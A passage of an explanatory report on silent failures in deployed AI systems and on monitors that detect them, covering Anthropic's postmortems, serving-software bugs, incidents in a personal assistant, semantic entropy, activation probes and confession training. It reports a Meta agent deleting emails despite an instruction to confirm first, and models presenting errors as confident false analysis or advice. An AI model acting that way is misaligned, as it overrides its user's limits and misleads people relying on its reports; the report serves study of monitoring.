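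Releasing a change in stages can greatly reduce the harm it does. A bad change might break checkout for every customer for two hours. If it goes to 1% of customers first and the software reverses it after ten minutes, customers lose an average of six seconds of service each. Rare faults are harder to catch. If a change spoils one order in 10,000 and the first group places 5,000 orders, the chance that even one spoiled order appears before the change goes to everyone is only about 39%.

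The software also has to measure the right thing. A broken checkout causes errors and missing orders, which are easy to detect. But when a change gives too many people access to data, everything keeps working, and error messages may even drop because the system denies fewer requests. The change at Meta could therefore have passed an ordinary staged rollout. Catching it would require an alarm on how many people can open sensitive data, or on unusual access to it.

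Reversing a change doesn't always undo its effects, either. If Meta restored its permissions, people would still know what they had read, and switching retention back on would not recover deleted snapshots. The administrator has only one server, so she can't try the change on a small group of servers first, although she could test it on a spare machine with a copy of the data. Companies have to pay for such test systems, run old and new settings side by side for a while, and wait longer for every good change.

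Wharton recommends rollback mechanisms, senior review and simulated outages, but doesn't say how many errors each of them catches. The two incidents don't provide such figures either, because Amazon and Meta have not said which checks the engineers used or skipped. For the storage change, the administrator would do best to run a preview first and then export the snapshots regardless of the result, because the two steps together take little time and guard against the worst outcome.

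### What the companies changed

Amazon says it has "addressed the issue and updated internal guidance" to help prevent similar problems. It has not said whether that means correcting the wiki page, telling engineers to verify AI advice or limiting how far one person's mistake can spread. Correcting the page would remove one bad source but leave any others in place. Wharton states as fact that Amazon introduced extra senior reviews for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies doing so.

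Meta resolved the exposure and, according to Techzine, emphasised that it needed further measures, but the reports name none. An obvious one would be to let the agent draft forum posts but not publish them until an engineer approves. The software would have to enforce this, because an instruction to the agent may not be enough. In February, Meta's head of AI safety and alignment, Summer Yue, said an agent built on the open-source OpenClaw platform had begun deleting her emails. Gupta recounts in *Meta AI agent goes rogue, leaks sensitive company and user data* that she had told it to confirm with her before taking any action, and had to run to her computer to stop it.

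## Faults that ran unnoticed in two deployed systems

A fault in the software that runs a model can make thousands of answers worse for weeks without setting off an alarm, whereas in the incidents at Amazon and Meta, one piece of bad advice led to one harmful change. Anthropic has published accounts of several of these software faults in Claude, and an independent researcher has described 22 incidents in a personal assistant. In both systems, people who thought the output looked wrong found most of the problems that automated tests had missed.

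### Three faults in Claude's servers

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three faults in the software and servers that run the models.

| Fault | Started | Models affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September, and throughout Anthropic's own service by 16 September |
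| Stray characters and syntax errors appeared in answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 28 August for the Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| The most probable token sometimes vanished | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault sent some short requests to servers set up for conversations of up to a million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period sent at least one message that went to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as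 the first, so the fault could affect one user repeatedly while another noticed nothing. It was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies' cloud services. On Amazon's, the share of affected requests peaked at 0.18%.

Anthropic gives no traffic shares for the other two faults. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer to an English question might contain a Thai greeting. The other was in a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable next tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results depending on factors such as how many requests the chip was handling together. A December 2024 patch had accidentally hidden this problem until August, when engineers removed the patch because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

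Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the early complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August. In one of its first notices, it said that an update had degraded Opus 4.1 between 25 and 28 August. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, gives the duration as 56.5 hours. By the end of that period, the routing fault had been running for more than three weeks, and it soon became much worse.

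Even after the investigation, Anthropic may have declared the trouble over too soon. On 12 September, ten minutes after adding Opus 3 to the list of affected models, it announced on the incident's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it saw no ongoing issues. According to the postmortem, the routing fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own service until 16 September.

### How recovery hides a fault

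Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers spot-check answers, and tries changes on a small group first. According to the postmortem, these evaluations missed what users were reporting, "in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes".

Most benchmarks score only the final result. A model gets the same credit for solving a problem directly as for making a mistake and correcting it. A fault that causes more mistakes therefore lowers the score only when the model fails to correct them.

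The better a model is at correcting itself, the harder a fault is to detect from its scores. In Silver and colleagues' experiment, the altered openings lowered the score of DeepSeek's R1 by about 7 points and that of Llama 3.3 70B, which recovered much less often, by about 53. If a fault had the same effect on 16% of requests, R1's average score would fall by only 1.1 points and Llama's by 8.5.

A drop of 1.1 points is also easy to mistake for chance, because a model that answers 90% of 1,000 test questions correctly will typically score about a point higher or lower on another 1,000 of the same kind.

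Mistakes that the model corrects can still harm users. They wait longer and may pay for the extra tokens. If the model is an agent, it may do something irreversible before it recovers. Suppose the storage chatbot can run commands, and it deletes the snapshots before it detects that the administrator needed them. Its final message could be accurate and apologetic, and a monitor that read only that message would find nothing wrong.

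A monitor could instead count events during a session, such as failed commands, repeated steps and changes of answer. Any one of these signs is unreliable, since a "Wait" in a reasoning trace usually leads back to the same answer. But if failed commands per session doubled overnight, engineers would have reason to check what had changed the day before.

Anthropic gives no figures for how much of the delay was due to recovery, and it describes its reliance on noisy evaluations as a more fundamental problem. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, and the three overlapping faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

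Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation. It also promised evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, continuous evaluations on the live service, and better tools for investigating users' reports.

Testing the live service would have helped detect the routing fault only once it had grown. When the fault affected 0.8% of requests, about eight of 1,000 test questions would have gone to the wrong servers, so the score would have fallen by less than a point even if the model had failed all eight. At 16%, about 160 would have been misrouted. Comparing the length of each request with the type of server that handled it would have caught the fault more directly, without anyone having to judge the quality of an answer.

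### Another decline in 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) again found three causes, this time mostly in the program around the model.

One was a deliberate trade-off. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen. In the company's tests, medium reasoning gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users disliked the change, and the company reversed it on 7 April.

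Another was a bug in a change that Anthropic released on 26 March. The change was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, but it cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

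The last cause was a new instruction, added on 16 April, that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and to 100 in a final response unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it removed the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic does not explain why the limit did harm. In Lee's experiment, cutting replies short mainly prevented models from correcting wrong answers, which may be part of the reason.

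InfoQ (2026) describes the original tests as too narrow to detect a 3% drop. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77%, a company would also need nearly 3,000 tasks for each version, or fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks.

In an outside analysis reported by InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 actions by the model. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code towards editing first. Such a change can show up in session files even when the finished code still passes its tests. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report, but InfoQ says it closely matches the symptoms she described.

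Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, test every change to its standing instructions more broadly, and release risky changes gradually. In 2025 it had promised more sensitive evaluations, but mainly to monitor its servers. The servers worked normally in 2026, so that year's complaints don't show whether those evaluations work. In both years, the company found the problems through users' reports.

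### Silent errors in other serving software

Many companies run models with open-source programs, which have similar faults. In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 90 silent errors from two popular ones, vLLM and SGLang, and studied the 70 that developers had closed. In all of them, the software kept answering requests without reporting an error while the quality of the output fell. The most common symptom, in 43.8% of cases, was normal-looking text that scored worse on benchmarks.

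One such error reduced the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a commonsense test by nearly 30%. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found that vLLM had restricted every layer of the model to nearby text, when it should have restricted only some. In one example, the faulty version was asked to total a food order. It correctly worked out that the sandwiches cost $15, the crisps $3 and the cookies $2. It then added 15 + 15 + 15 and gave a total of $100, when the right answer was $29. The answer contradicts itself, so a check of the text alone could have caught the error.

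In about half of the cases, developers looked for the cause by running the same model in another program and comparing the two. Gu and colleagues' system, Ekka, automates this. It gives both programs the same input and compares the numbers that each part of the model produces. Because computers round numbers, even two correct programs differ slightly, so Ekka calculates

*R* = ‖*X*_T − *Y*_R‖ / (‖*X*_R − *Y*_R‖ + ε),

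where *X*_T is the output of one part in the suspect program, *X*_R is the trusted program's output at similar precision, *Y*_R is the trusted program's output at full precision, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A value near 1 means that the suspect program is about as far off as ordinary rounding would make it. In the known errors, nearly all the sound parts stayed below 1.41, while the faulty ones ranged from 3.13 to more than 1,000. Ekka looks for the earliest part after which the ratio stays above 1.5.

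On 17 known errors, Ekka's top three candidates included the faulty part in 80% of single attempts. For 88% of the errors, they included it in at least one of five attempts. Each case cost about $30. Ekka also diagnosed four errors that were still open, one of which is among the 17, and developers confirmed all four.

Ekka needs a known problem and questions that reproduce it, so somebody has to notice the decline first. It is also unsuited to some of the faults in Claude. The routing fault involved a working model on the wrong server, and the fault with vanishing tokens could change when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

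Faults can also arise between an application and the model. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a case in which two requests in the same conversation overlapped, and the one that finished last overwrote what the other had added to the history. The model then answered from an incomplete conversation, while the software reported success for every request. Pandey and Singh noticed the fault only because they were testing how consistent a model stays over a long conversation.

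### When an error becomes a plausible story

In all these cases, the fault made a model's work worse. A model can also mistake an error message for information and write something convincing about it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes this happening in a personal assistant that Wu built on OpenClaw and ran on one Mac from March 2026. The assistant had about 40 scheduled jobs, including daily digests of news and notes, and could send messages through WhatsApp and Discord. By the end of the study, it had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks.

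Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator reported that all was well.

| What hid the failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The live computer differed from the test computer | 1 | A command was missing on the Mac, so a safety script reported every tool as unavailable |
| The code relied on a wrong assumption | 4 | The model left out a line that a program expected, and a separator mark appeared as a message's title |
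| The error message lost its meaning on the way | 5 | An alert about a used-up quota arrived only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| The system turned a failure into false content | 4 | A digest announced a software release that had not happened |
| Someone missed a step, or a diagnostic tool was blind | 8 | A new daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

These counts come from one system over eight weeks. Wu classified the incidents with the help of Claude, which had also helped build the system, write the incident reports and draft the paper. No outsider repeated the classification, though Wu has published all 22 reports so that others can check it.

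Wu calls the fourth row "fail-plausible", meaning that the system turns an internal error into false output that is coherent and fits its context. Unlike an ordinary silent failure, which leaves the user without information she should have had, a fail-plausible one gives her false information that looks like the system's normal work.

One fault began with a single bad character in text the system had collected from the web. A nightly job used a model to find interesting signals in about 290 notes, then used a model again to combine them.

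1. The bad character interrupted the program while it was writing a request, so it sent only part of the request.
2. The receiving software rejected the incomplete request with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. The program printed this message in the same place as its results, and the job saved it as a result.
4. In the second stage, the model received error messages where it should have had signals from the notes. Its instructions were to find connections between subjects, so it wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models.)
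5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The notes contained no such crisis. All the tests still passed, because each program had run as written. Wu added several protections, the most important of which was a change of a few characters that sent error messages to a separate channel. That breaks the chain at the third step, so the model never receives the error.

In the second example, the model invented operational advice. A monitoring program sent an alert, and the system saved it in the chat history as if the assistant had written it. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about the system's design. The model replied that it had "received the system alert follow-up task" and told the user to open the Mac's settings and grant Full Disk Access to cron, a program that starts scheduled jobs. That permission gives access to files that macOS normally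 protects, and the jobs cron starts could have gained it too.

Weeks later, Wu discovered that the lack of this permission was causing a different problem, in the system's backups. The model had no evidence of that when it gave the advice, so it was partly right by luck. Such advice is harder for a monitor to catch than nonsense. The setting exists and fixes some problems, so a monitor that checked the instruction against Apple's documentation might have approved it. The monitor would have needed to check whether anything in the conversation gave the user a reason to change the setting.

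Wu blames the system for supplying bad material, since the models handled it as they would any other text. Outdated documents misled models in much the same way in Ahmed and colleagues' experiments. The assistant now keeps alerts out of the chat history, labels the reliability of its sources and explicitly tells its models not to invent things. In one job, the kinds of wording these instructions targeted, such as claims that one event must have led to another, fell by 53–92%. This measures phrasing, and the model could still invent things in more cautious language.

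### Who noticed, and how long it took

The periods of silence in Wu's study range from 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved a note in a file that the system used for control messages. The system then instructed the model to answer every message with a code meaning "nothing to report", and another program deleted the code before sending the reply. The user received nothing, even though every component worked as designed.

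In the 60-day case, backups to an external drive kept failing. macOS was blocking both the backup job and the tools Wu used to investigate. These tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. Wu tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks, so the operators must have known about the failure for part of those 60 days. The figure is better read as the time it took to find the cause than as the time the failure went unnoticed.

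Wu estimates that a person reading the system's output found about 70% of the failures. The clues were often simple, such as a digest that seemed shallow or an analysis that never arrived. Wu also spent 30 minutes a week looking through the output without writing any code, and kept finding problems that the automated checks had missed.

The 70% is a share of the failures that somebody eventually found, so it does not mean that a reader catches 70% of errors. It leaves out failures that are still hidden and errors that the tests caught at once, which never became silent incidents. Wu acknowledges both limits and adds that this operator may have been unusually attentive. Yazan and colleagues found that many people never check a chatbot's answers elsewhere, so users of other systems may notice much less.

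Reading also catches some failures more easily than others. Anyone expecting a daily report can see that it is missing, but a well-written report about a false crisis gives the reader little reason to doubt it. Wu has tried to automate some of this reading with a model that criticises the previous day's output. The model found real problems, including one fabrication, but it had faults of its own, including a quirk in how it sampled the text that led it to report a cut-off message that did not exist.

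### Checks that checked nothing

After the first 15 incidents, Wu asked whether the daily audit could have caught each one in advance. It would have given a partial warning for two and fully caught none. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. Wu then asked whether the checks added after each incident would stop the same kind of problem from returning. Wu judged that they would, at least partly, for 13 of the 15, counting any that scored half or more.

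The zero is weaker evidence against the audit than it seems, because the audit ran every day and a failure it could recognise would probably have set it off and never become a silent incident. We therefore can't tell from the study how many failures the audit prevented. The 13 out of 15 figure is a judgement by the people who wrote the new checks, who had only a few weeks to see whether the problems came back. Wu does have evidence that fixing a single instance is not enough. Two days after one mistake was fixed, an automated tool repeated it in eight other programs.

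Sixty-seven of the checks had never worked. The program that ran them looked for each check's code under a particular name in a settings file, but the code for these checks was stored under another name. For months, the program found nothing, ran an empty piece of code, which cannot fail, and recorded a pass. The 67 amount to about one in twelve of the checks in place at the end of the study.

Wu found them through a practice called sabotage validation. Anyone who adds a check must deliberately cause the problem it is meant to detect, confirm that the alarm goes off, and undo the damage. When Wu did this for a new rule, no alarm went off, and the search for the reason led to the 67. The same practice exposed checks that searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text, so they would have passed no matter what the rest of the code contained.

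The company with the storage chatbot could test a monitor this way by feeding it the answer "You can safely switch retention off" and checking whether the monitor flags it. The company should also feed it correct advice, because a monitor that flagged every answer would pass the first test. It should run both tests on a copy of the system, where a planted instruction can't reach an administrator.

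A check that catches a planted fault is running, but it may still miss subtler versions of that fault. In Tsui's experiments, models corrected planted errors far more often than their own, and a monitor could likewise catch planted faults more often than real ones. People can plant only the faults they think of, so planting faults would have helped little with the 12 incidents of a kind nobody had considered.

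Real faults make better test material, and Anthropic has used one. After fixing the Claude Code bug that cleared old reasoning, it gave the faulty change to its automated code reviewer. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, while the older Opus 4.6 missed it. Anthropic does not report how often Opus 4.7 flags sound changes, so it is hard to say whether an engineer would have taken this warning seriously in March.

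## Detecting errors by asking the same model again

Many of the checks described so far compare an answer with something outside the model, such as a current manual or a second program, but operators often have nothing suitable to compare it with. A model that lacks a fact has to guess, and its guesses often vary, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. Some monitors therefore ask the same model the question again and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign of error.

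### Contradictions between two sentences

Mündler and colleagues built an early monitor of this kind in 2023, which checks a text sentence by sentence. In their example, ChatGPT wrote that the computer vision researcher William T. Freeman "was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States."

1. A small program splits a fact from the sentence into three parts, here "he", "was born" and the date.
2. The model receives the preceding text and the first two parts, and writes a new sentence that supplies the third. ChatGPT wrote, "He was born in 1960."
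3. A model, which can be the same one, explains whether the two sentences contradict each other and then answers yes or no.
4. If the answer is yes, the model removes the conflicting information. The sentence became "William T. Freeman was born in the United States."
5. The software repeats the process, three times in their experiments, and deletes any sentence that still conflicts.

Freeman was born in 1957, so both dates were wrong. The method removed the error without finding the right answer.

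The researchers tested the method on 360 encyclopedia-style texts by four models. It drew out contradictions in 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences, 17.7% of ChatGPT's and 22.9% of those by Vicuna-13B, a small open model. When ChatGPT checked its own sentences, it caught 83.2% of the contradictions, and 84.2% of the pairs it flagged were real contradictions. The revisions removed 89.5% of them. When Vicuna-13B checked ChatGPT's sentences, it caught only 25.1% of the contradictions. Checking a text with ChatGPT took 79 times as many tokens as writing it and cost about four cents at 2023 prices.

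The 83.2% is the share of contradictions detected, not of errors. If the model makes the same mistake in both sentences, they don't contradict each other on that point, so the method probably misses more than 16.8% of errors.

Like the silent rewrite that kept the error in the storage advice, automatic revision can also remove a correct warning. An operator could avoid this by stopping after the third step and using the contradiction as a flag.

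### Semantic entropy

Two guesses can agree by luck. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used more samples and turned the amount of disagreement into a score. Their software asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in how it picks each token. Another language model then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" would go together. The score is

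*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the share of the answers in a group and the sum covers all groups. (The full version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but simple counting worked about as well.)

Suppose the software asks the storage chatbot ten times what happens to existing snapshots when retention is switched off. Five answers say they stay, three say they disappear, and two say it depends on the software version. Then

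*H* = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03.

If all ten answers mean that the snapshots stay, they form one group with *p* = 1, and *H* is 0. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum *H*, 2.30.

Grouping answers by meaning prevents ten wordings of one right answer from looking like disagreement, but the software can group answers badly. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the software put these in separate groups and raised a false alarm. Operational advice could also cause false alarms, because there may be several sound ways to back up a server.

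The formula does not set a threshold for flagging an answer. Farquhar and colleagues have the system refuse a chosen share of questions, starting with the highest-scoring. An operator could instead score a few hundred answers already known to be right or wrong, then pick a threshold that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate. A threshold of 0.6 would flag the 5–3–2 split above but pass an 8–2 split, which scores 0.50. The operator would need to repeat this process after changing the model or the kind of question.

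Researchers usually report the AUROC to compare methods without choosing a threshold. This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping the answers and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

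A monitor with an AUROC of 0.79 and a 10% false-alarm rate would catch only about 44% of the errors if the scores of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, it would flag 22 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 right ones. Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, so this is only a rough guide.

Longer answers need to be checked claim by claim, because two accounts of the same subject can cover different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues split 21 short biographies by GPT-4 into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and averaged the entropy for each claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a simpler adaptation that sorts 25 new answers by whether they support, contradict or don't address the claim. Either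 approach could check each instruction in a long piece of storage advice.

### Later tests

Results since then have been mixed. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, testing each detector on the same answers from four open models. The table gives the range of AUROC across the models for three of the detectors. The detector in the second column uses only the token probabilities from one answer. The one in the third column is SAPLMA, a classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

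| Task | Semantic entropy | Token probabilities | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 0.59–0.66 | 0.67–0.76 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Summarising | 0.52–0.56 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.57–0.67 |
| School maths | 0.51–0.62 | 0.63–0.78 | 0.75–0.83 |
| Writing code | 0.57–0.67 | 0.54–0.68 | 0.60–0.73 |
| Calling software tools | 0.60–0.63 (two models) | 0.66–0.83 | 0.86–0.93 |

On questions, semantic entropy did worse for every model than the token probabilities of a single answer, even though it needs several answers. *BEACON* (2026) reports a similarly low 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark. Its rival method, which combines semantic entropy with 30 other measurements, reached 0.825 in its best run.

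The lower scores do not mean the original result was wrong. Li and colleagues drew five samples per question instead of ten, which hides some disagreement. If a model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, all five samples will repeat it in 33% of cases, but all ten will in only 11%. Farquhar and colleagues had also withheld the passages that came with some of their questions so that the models would make more errors, which suited a method that detects guessing. Li and colleagues' tasks include multiple-choice questions and questions with a supporting passage, where guessing may explain fewer of the errors.

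### Reading the model's activations

Sampling ten answers to check one takes a lot of compute. Another kind of detector needs only the original answer, because it uses the model's internal numbers, called activations. Developers record the activations for answers known to be right or wrong, then train a small classifier, often called a probe, to tell the two apart. Checking a new answer then takes very little extra compute. But the developer needs access to the model's internals, which companies that pay to use a closed model usually don't have.

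A probe can detect errors when the model's stated confidence gives no warning. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) shows two maths solutions from a small Qwen model that rated its confidence at 5 out of 5 both times. The probe, which gives higher scores to likelier errors, scored the right solution at 0.004 and the wrong one at 0.932. (These are two chosen examples.)

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether a probe trained on one subject works on another. They asked five open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) 1,000 questions in each of six subjects. For every neuron, one of the hundreds of thousands of small units in a model, they multiplied its activation by the strength of its outgoing connections. They then trained the probe, a classifier that keeps only the few neurons that best predict wrong answers.

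The average AUROC was 0.783 when the classifier was tested on the subject it had learned from, and 0.563 on a different subject. Assuming the same bell curves as before, a monitor with a 10% false-alarm rate would catch about 43% of errors on the same subject and about 15% on a different one. A monitor that flagged answers at random would catch 10%. The classifier did poorly on computer code even when it was trained on code, with an AUROC of 0.585.

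A classifier may have done worse on a new subject partly because the task changed too. The general-knowledge questions were trivia, the finance task was to classify the sentiment of a sentence, and the code task was to spot security flaws.

Other experiments suggest that probes transfer well only between similar tasks. In *Hidden Error Awareness*, probes trained on maths scored 0.54–0.55 on school science questions, while probes trained on those questions scored 0.63–0.69. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained detectors on two question sets and tested them on a third, with poor results. However, in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues moved probes between a science set and a trivia set, both with short factual answers, and still got 0.86–0.92 on errors that varied between samples.

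*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports scores of 0.837–0.943 on a new set of questions for a probe that reads the activations of a separate model. The default threshold worked less well on the new questions, so an operator would have to set it again. The safest course for the storage chatbot would be to train the probe on storage questions, but someone would have to label many of the chatbot's answers as right or wrong.

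### Errors the model makes every time

If the storage chatbot relies on the outdated wiki page, it may answer all ten times that the snapshots stay, which gives a semantic entropy of zero. The same can happen when a model has learned a common misconception. Mündler et al. and Farquhar et al. both acknowledge that their methods miss such errors.

To measure the problem, Tan and colleagues called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. The table gives the range of AUROC across four open models and two question sets.

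| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The first row confirms that semantic entropy works well on the errors it was designed for. It fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition, since the researchers selected errors that show no disagreement. Its score there often falls below 0.5 because right answers sometimes vary a little, so they look riskier than these errors.

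Probes also did worse on self-consistent errors but remained well above chance, so the activations must contain some evidence of error that does not show up in repeated answers. Adding a probe on a different model improved detection, because models often make different self-consistent errors.

How much this limits a monitor depends on how common such errors are. Tan and colleagues counted them in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Suppose a small model makes 300 errors in 1,000 answers and a larger one makes 120, with 60 self-consistent errors each. The share of errors that produce no disagreement is then 20% for the small model and 50% for the larger one.

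The AUROC figures allow a very rough estimate of the real share. If a share *w* of errors is self-consistent, the AUROC for all errors is

*w* × (AUROC for self-consistent errors) + (1 − *w*) × (AUROC for errors that vary).

Tan and colleagues' results for semantic entropy average 0.46 on self-consistent errors and 0.88 on other errors. If those averages held in the other experiments, Farquhar and colleagues' overall figure of 0.79 would imply that about a fifth of errors were self-consistent, and Li and colleagues' average of 0.62 on questions would imply over 60%. The second estimate is probably too high, because an error is more likely to look consistent in five samples than in ten. The three experiments used different models and questions, so the share of self-consistent errors remains uncertain.

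The count also depends on how researchers draw the samples. Tan and colleagues sampled with less randomness than Farquhar and colleagues, which makes answers more alike and more errors self-consistent. But Tan and colleagues' definition excludes an error that the model repeats in 14 of the 15 samples, although semantic entropy would probably miss it too.

Changing the question slightly can expose errors that repeating it does not. In an example from *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the model has to choose which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. and was not associated with the All-Stars. The second condition rules out Clapton, but the model chooses him anyway, possibly because it associates Warner Bros. more strongly with him than with Stewart.

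One method finds the keyword that most influenced the model's choice, removes it and has the model answer again. If the keyword was misleading the model, the model then tends to give the right answer. If the first answer was right, removing the keyword tends to leave the model undecided between the two answers. The method reached an AUROC of 0.910 on questions about scientists for which the model had shown it knew the necessary facts.

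The method compares two known candidate answers, which an administrator asking an open question would not have. It also depends on the model having the right information. Tong and colleagues recommend checking against outside evidence when the model's knowledge is wrong, and using methods such as semantic entropy when its reasoning is unstable.

### Valid tickets for the wrong order

When a model's output goes to a program instead of a person, the simplest monitor checks whether the output has the right format. *Clean Tickets, Wrong Orders* (Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this check can miss. In its demonstration, a small model with 0.8 billion parameters turns typed pizza orders into tickets such as "pizza 2 medium extra cheese" and answers "?" to anything that is not on the menu. The model runs in the customer's browser, so the operator has no server log to check for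 mistakes.

They tested it on 1,357 orders written by people.

| Outcome | Orders | Share | Can the software detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 1,197 | 88.2% | No error |
| Real order refused with "?" | 27 | 2.0% | Yes |
| Ticket the software can't read | 84 | 6.2% | Yes |
| Valid ticket for the wrong order | 49 | 3.6% | No |

In 111 cases, the software can detect the failure and prompt the customer to try again. The 49 valid but wrong tickets are silent errors, which make up 31% of all failures and 3.9% of the valid tickets. One left out a coke, and another combined two pizzas into one with "small" as a topping.

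*Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues, 2026), the companion study, found no method that catches these tickets. A common safeguard forces the model to follow the format of a valid ticket, but a correctly formatted ticket can still be wrong. Forcing the 84 unreadable tickets into that format might turn some of them into silent errors.

The study did find a way to reduce silent errors. The researchers trained two small models to write the same orders in six formats, including brackets, symbols and ordinary words. One model made silent errors at a rate of 4.5% with ordinary words and 10.3% with the dataset's original bracketed format. The other model's rates were 10.0% and 17.9%. Ordinary words helped partly because the model can write "no onions" much as the customer did, without translating it into a code. For the first model, silent errors about what to leave out fell from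 2.0% of orders to 0.2%.

Most of the improvement came from errors becoming visible. In the first model, silent errors fell by 5.8 percentage points, but exactly right tickets rose by only 1.7 points. Unreadable tickets rose by 4.0 points, from 0.6% to 4.6%. This still helps the customer, who can repeat an order that fails but may not notice a wrong one until she opens the box.

Refusals also have drawbacks. With the ordinary-word format, the first model refused 6.1% of real orders that contained a greeting, "please" or "thanks", compared with 2.6% of other orders. The computer-generated training orders did not include such phrases.

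Neither paper tests whether repeated sampling would catch the wrong tickets. The demonstration always picks the most probable next token, so running an order again should produce the same ticket. An operator could add randomness and compare ten tickets, but this would catch only errors that vary between runs. Generating ten tickets in a row would also be slow, taking roughly 4 to 30 seconds, because the median order took between 0.38 and 2.99 seconds on the three laptops tested.

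## Detecting errors through a second report or a second model

Repeated sampling catches errors that vary from one answer to the next, but misses those a model makes every time. To catch those, a monitor can ask the model for a separate report on what it got wrong, or give the answer to a different model to review. Both approaches can also miss errors, because a model can't report a mistake it hasn't detected, and two models often make the same mistake.

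### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for obtaining such reports. A confession is a second output, written after the answer, on how well the answer followed the model's instructions. OpenAI trained a version of its reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking in these steps:

1. The model receives a task and writes an answer, which earns a reward for correctness, helpfulness, style and so on, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
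2. In some cases, a system message then asks for a confession.
3. The model lists every instruction, stated or implied, that the answer should have followed. It writes whether the answer complied with each one, and adds anything it was unsure about.
4. Another model scores the confession for completeness, accuracy and coverage of uncertainties.
5. Training makes high-scoring confessions more likely. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

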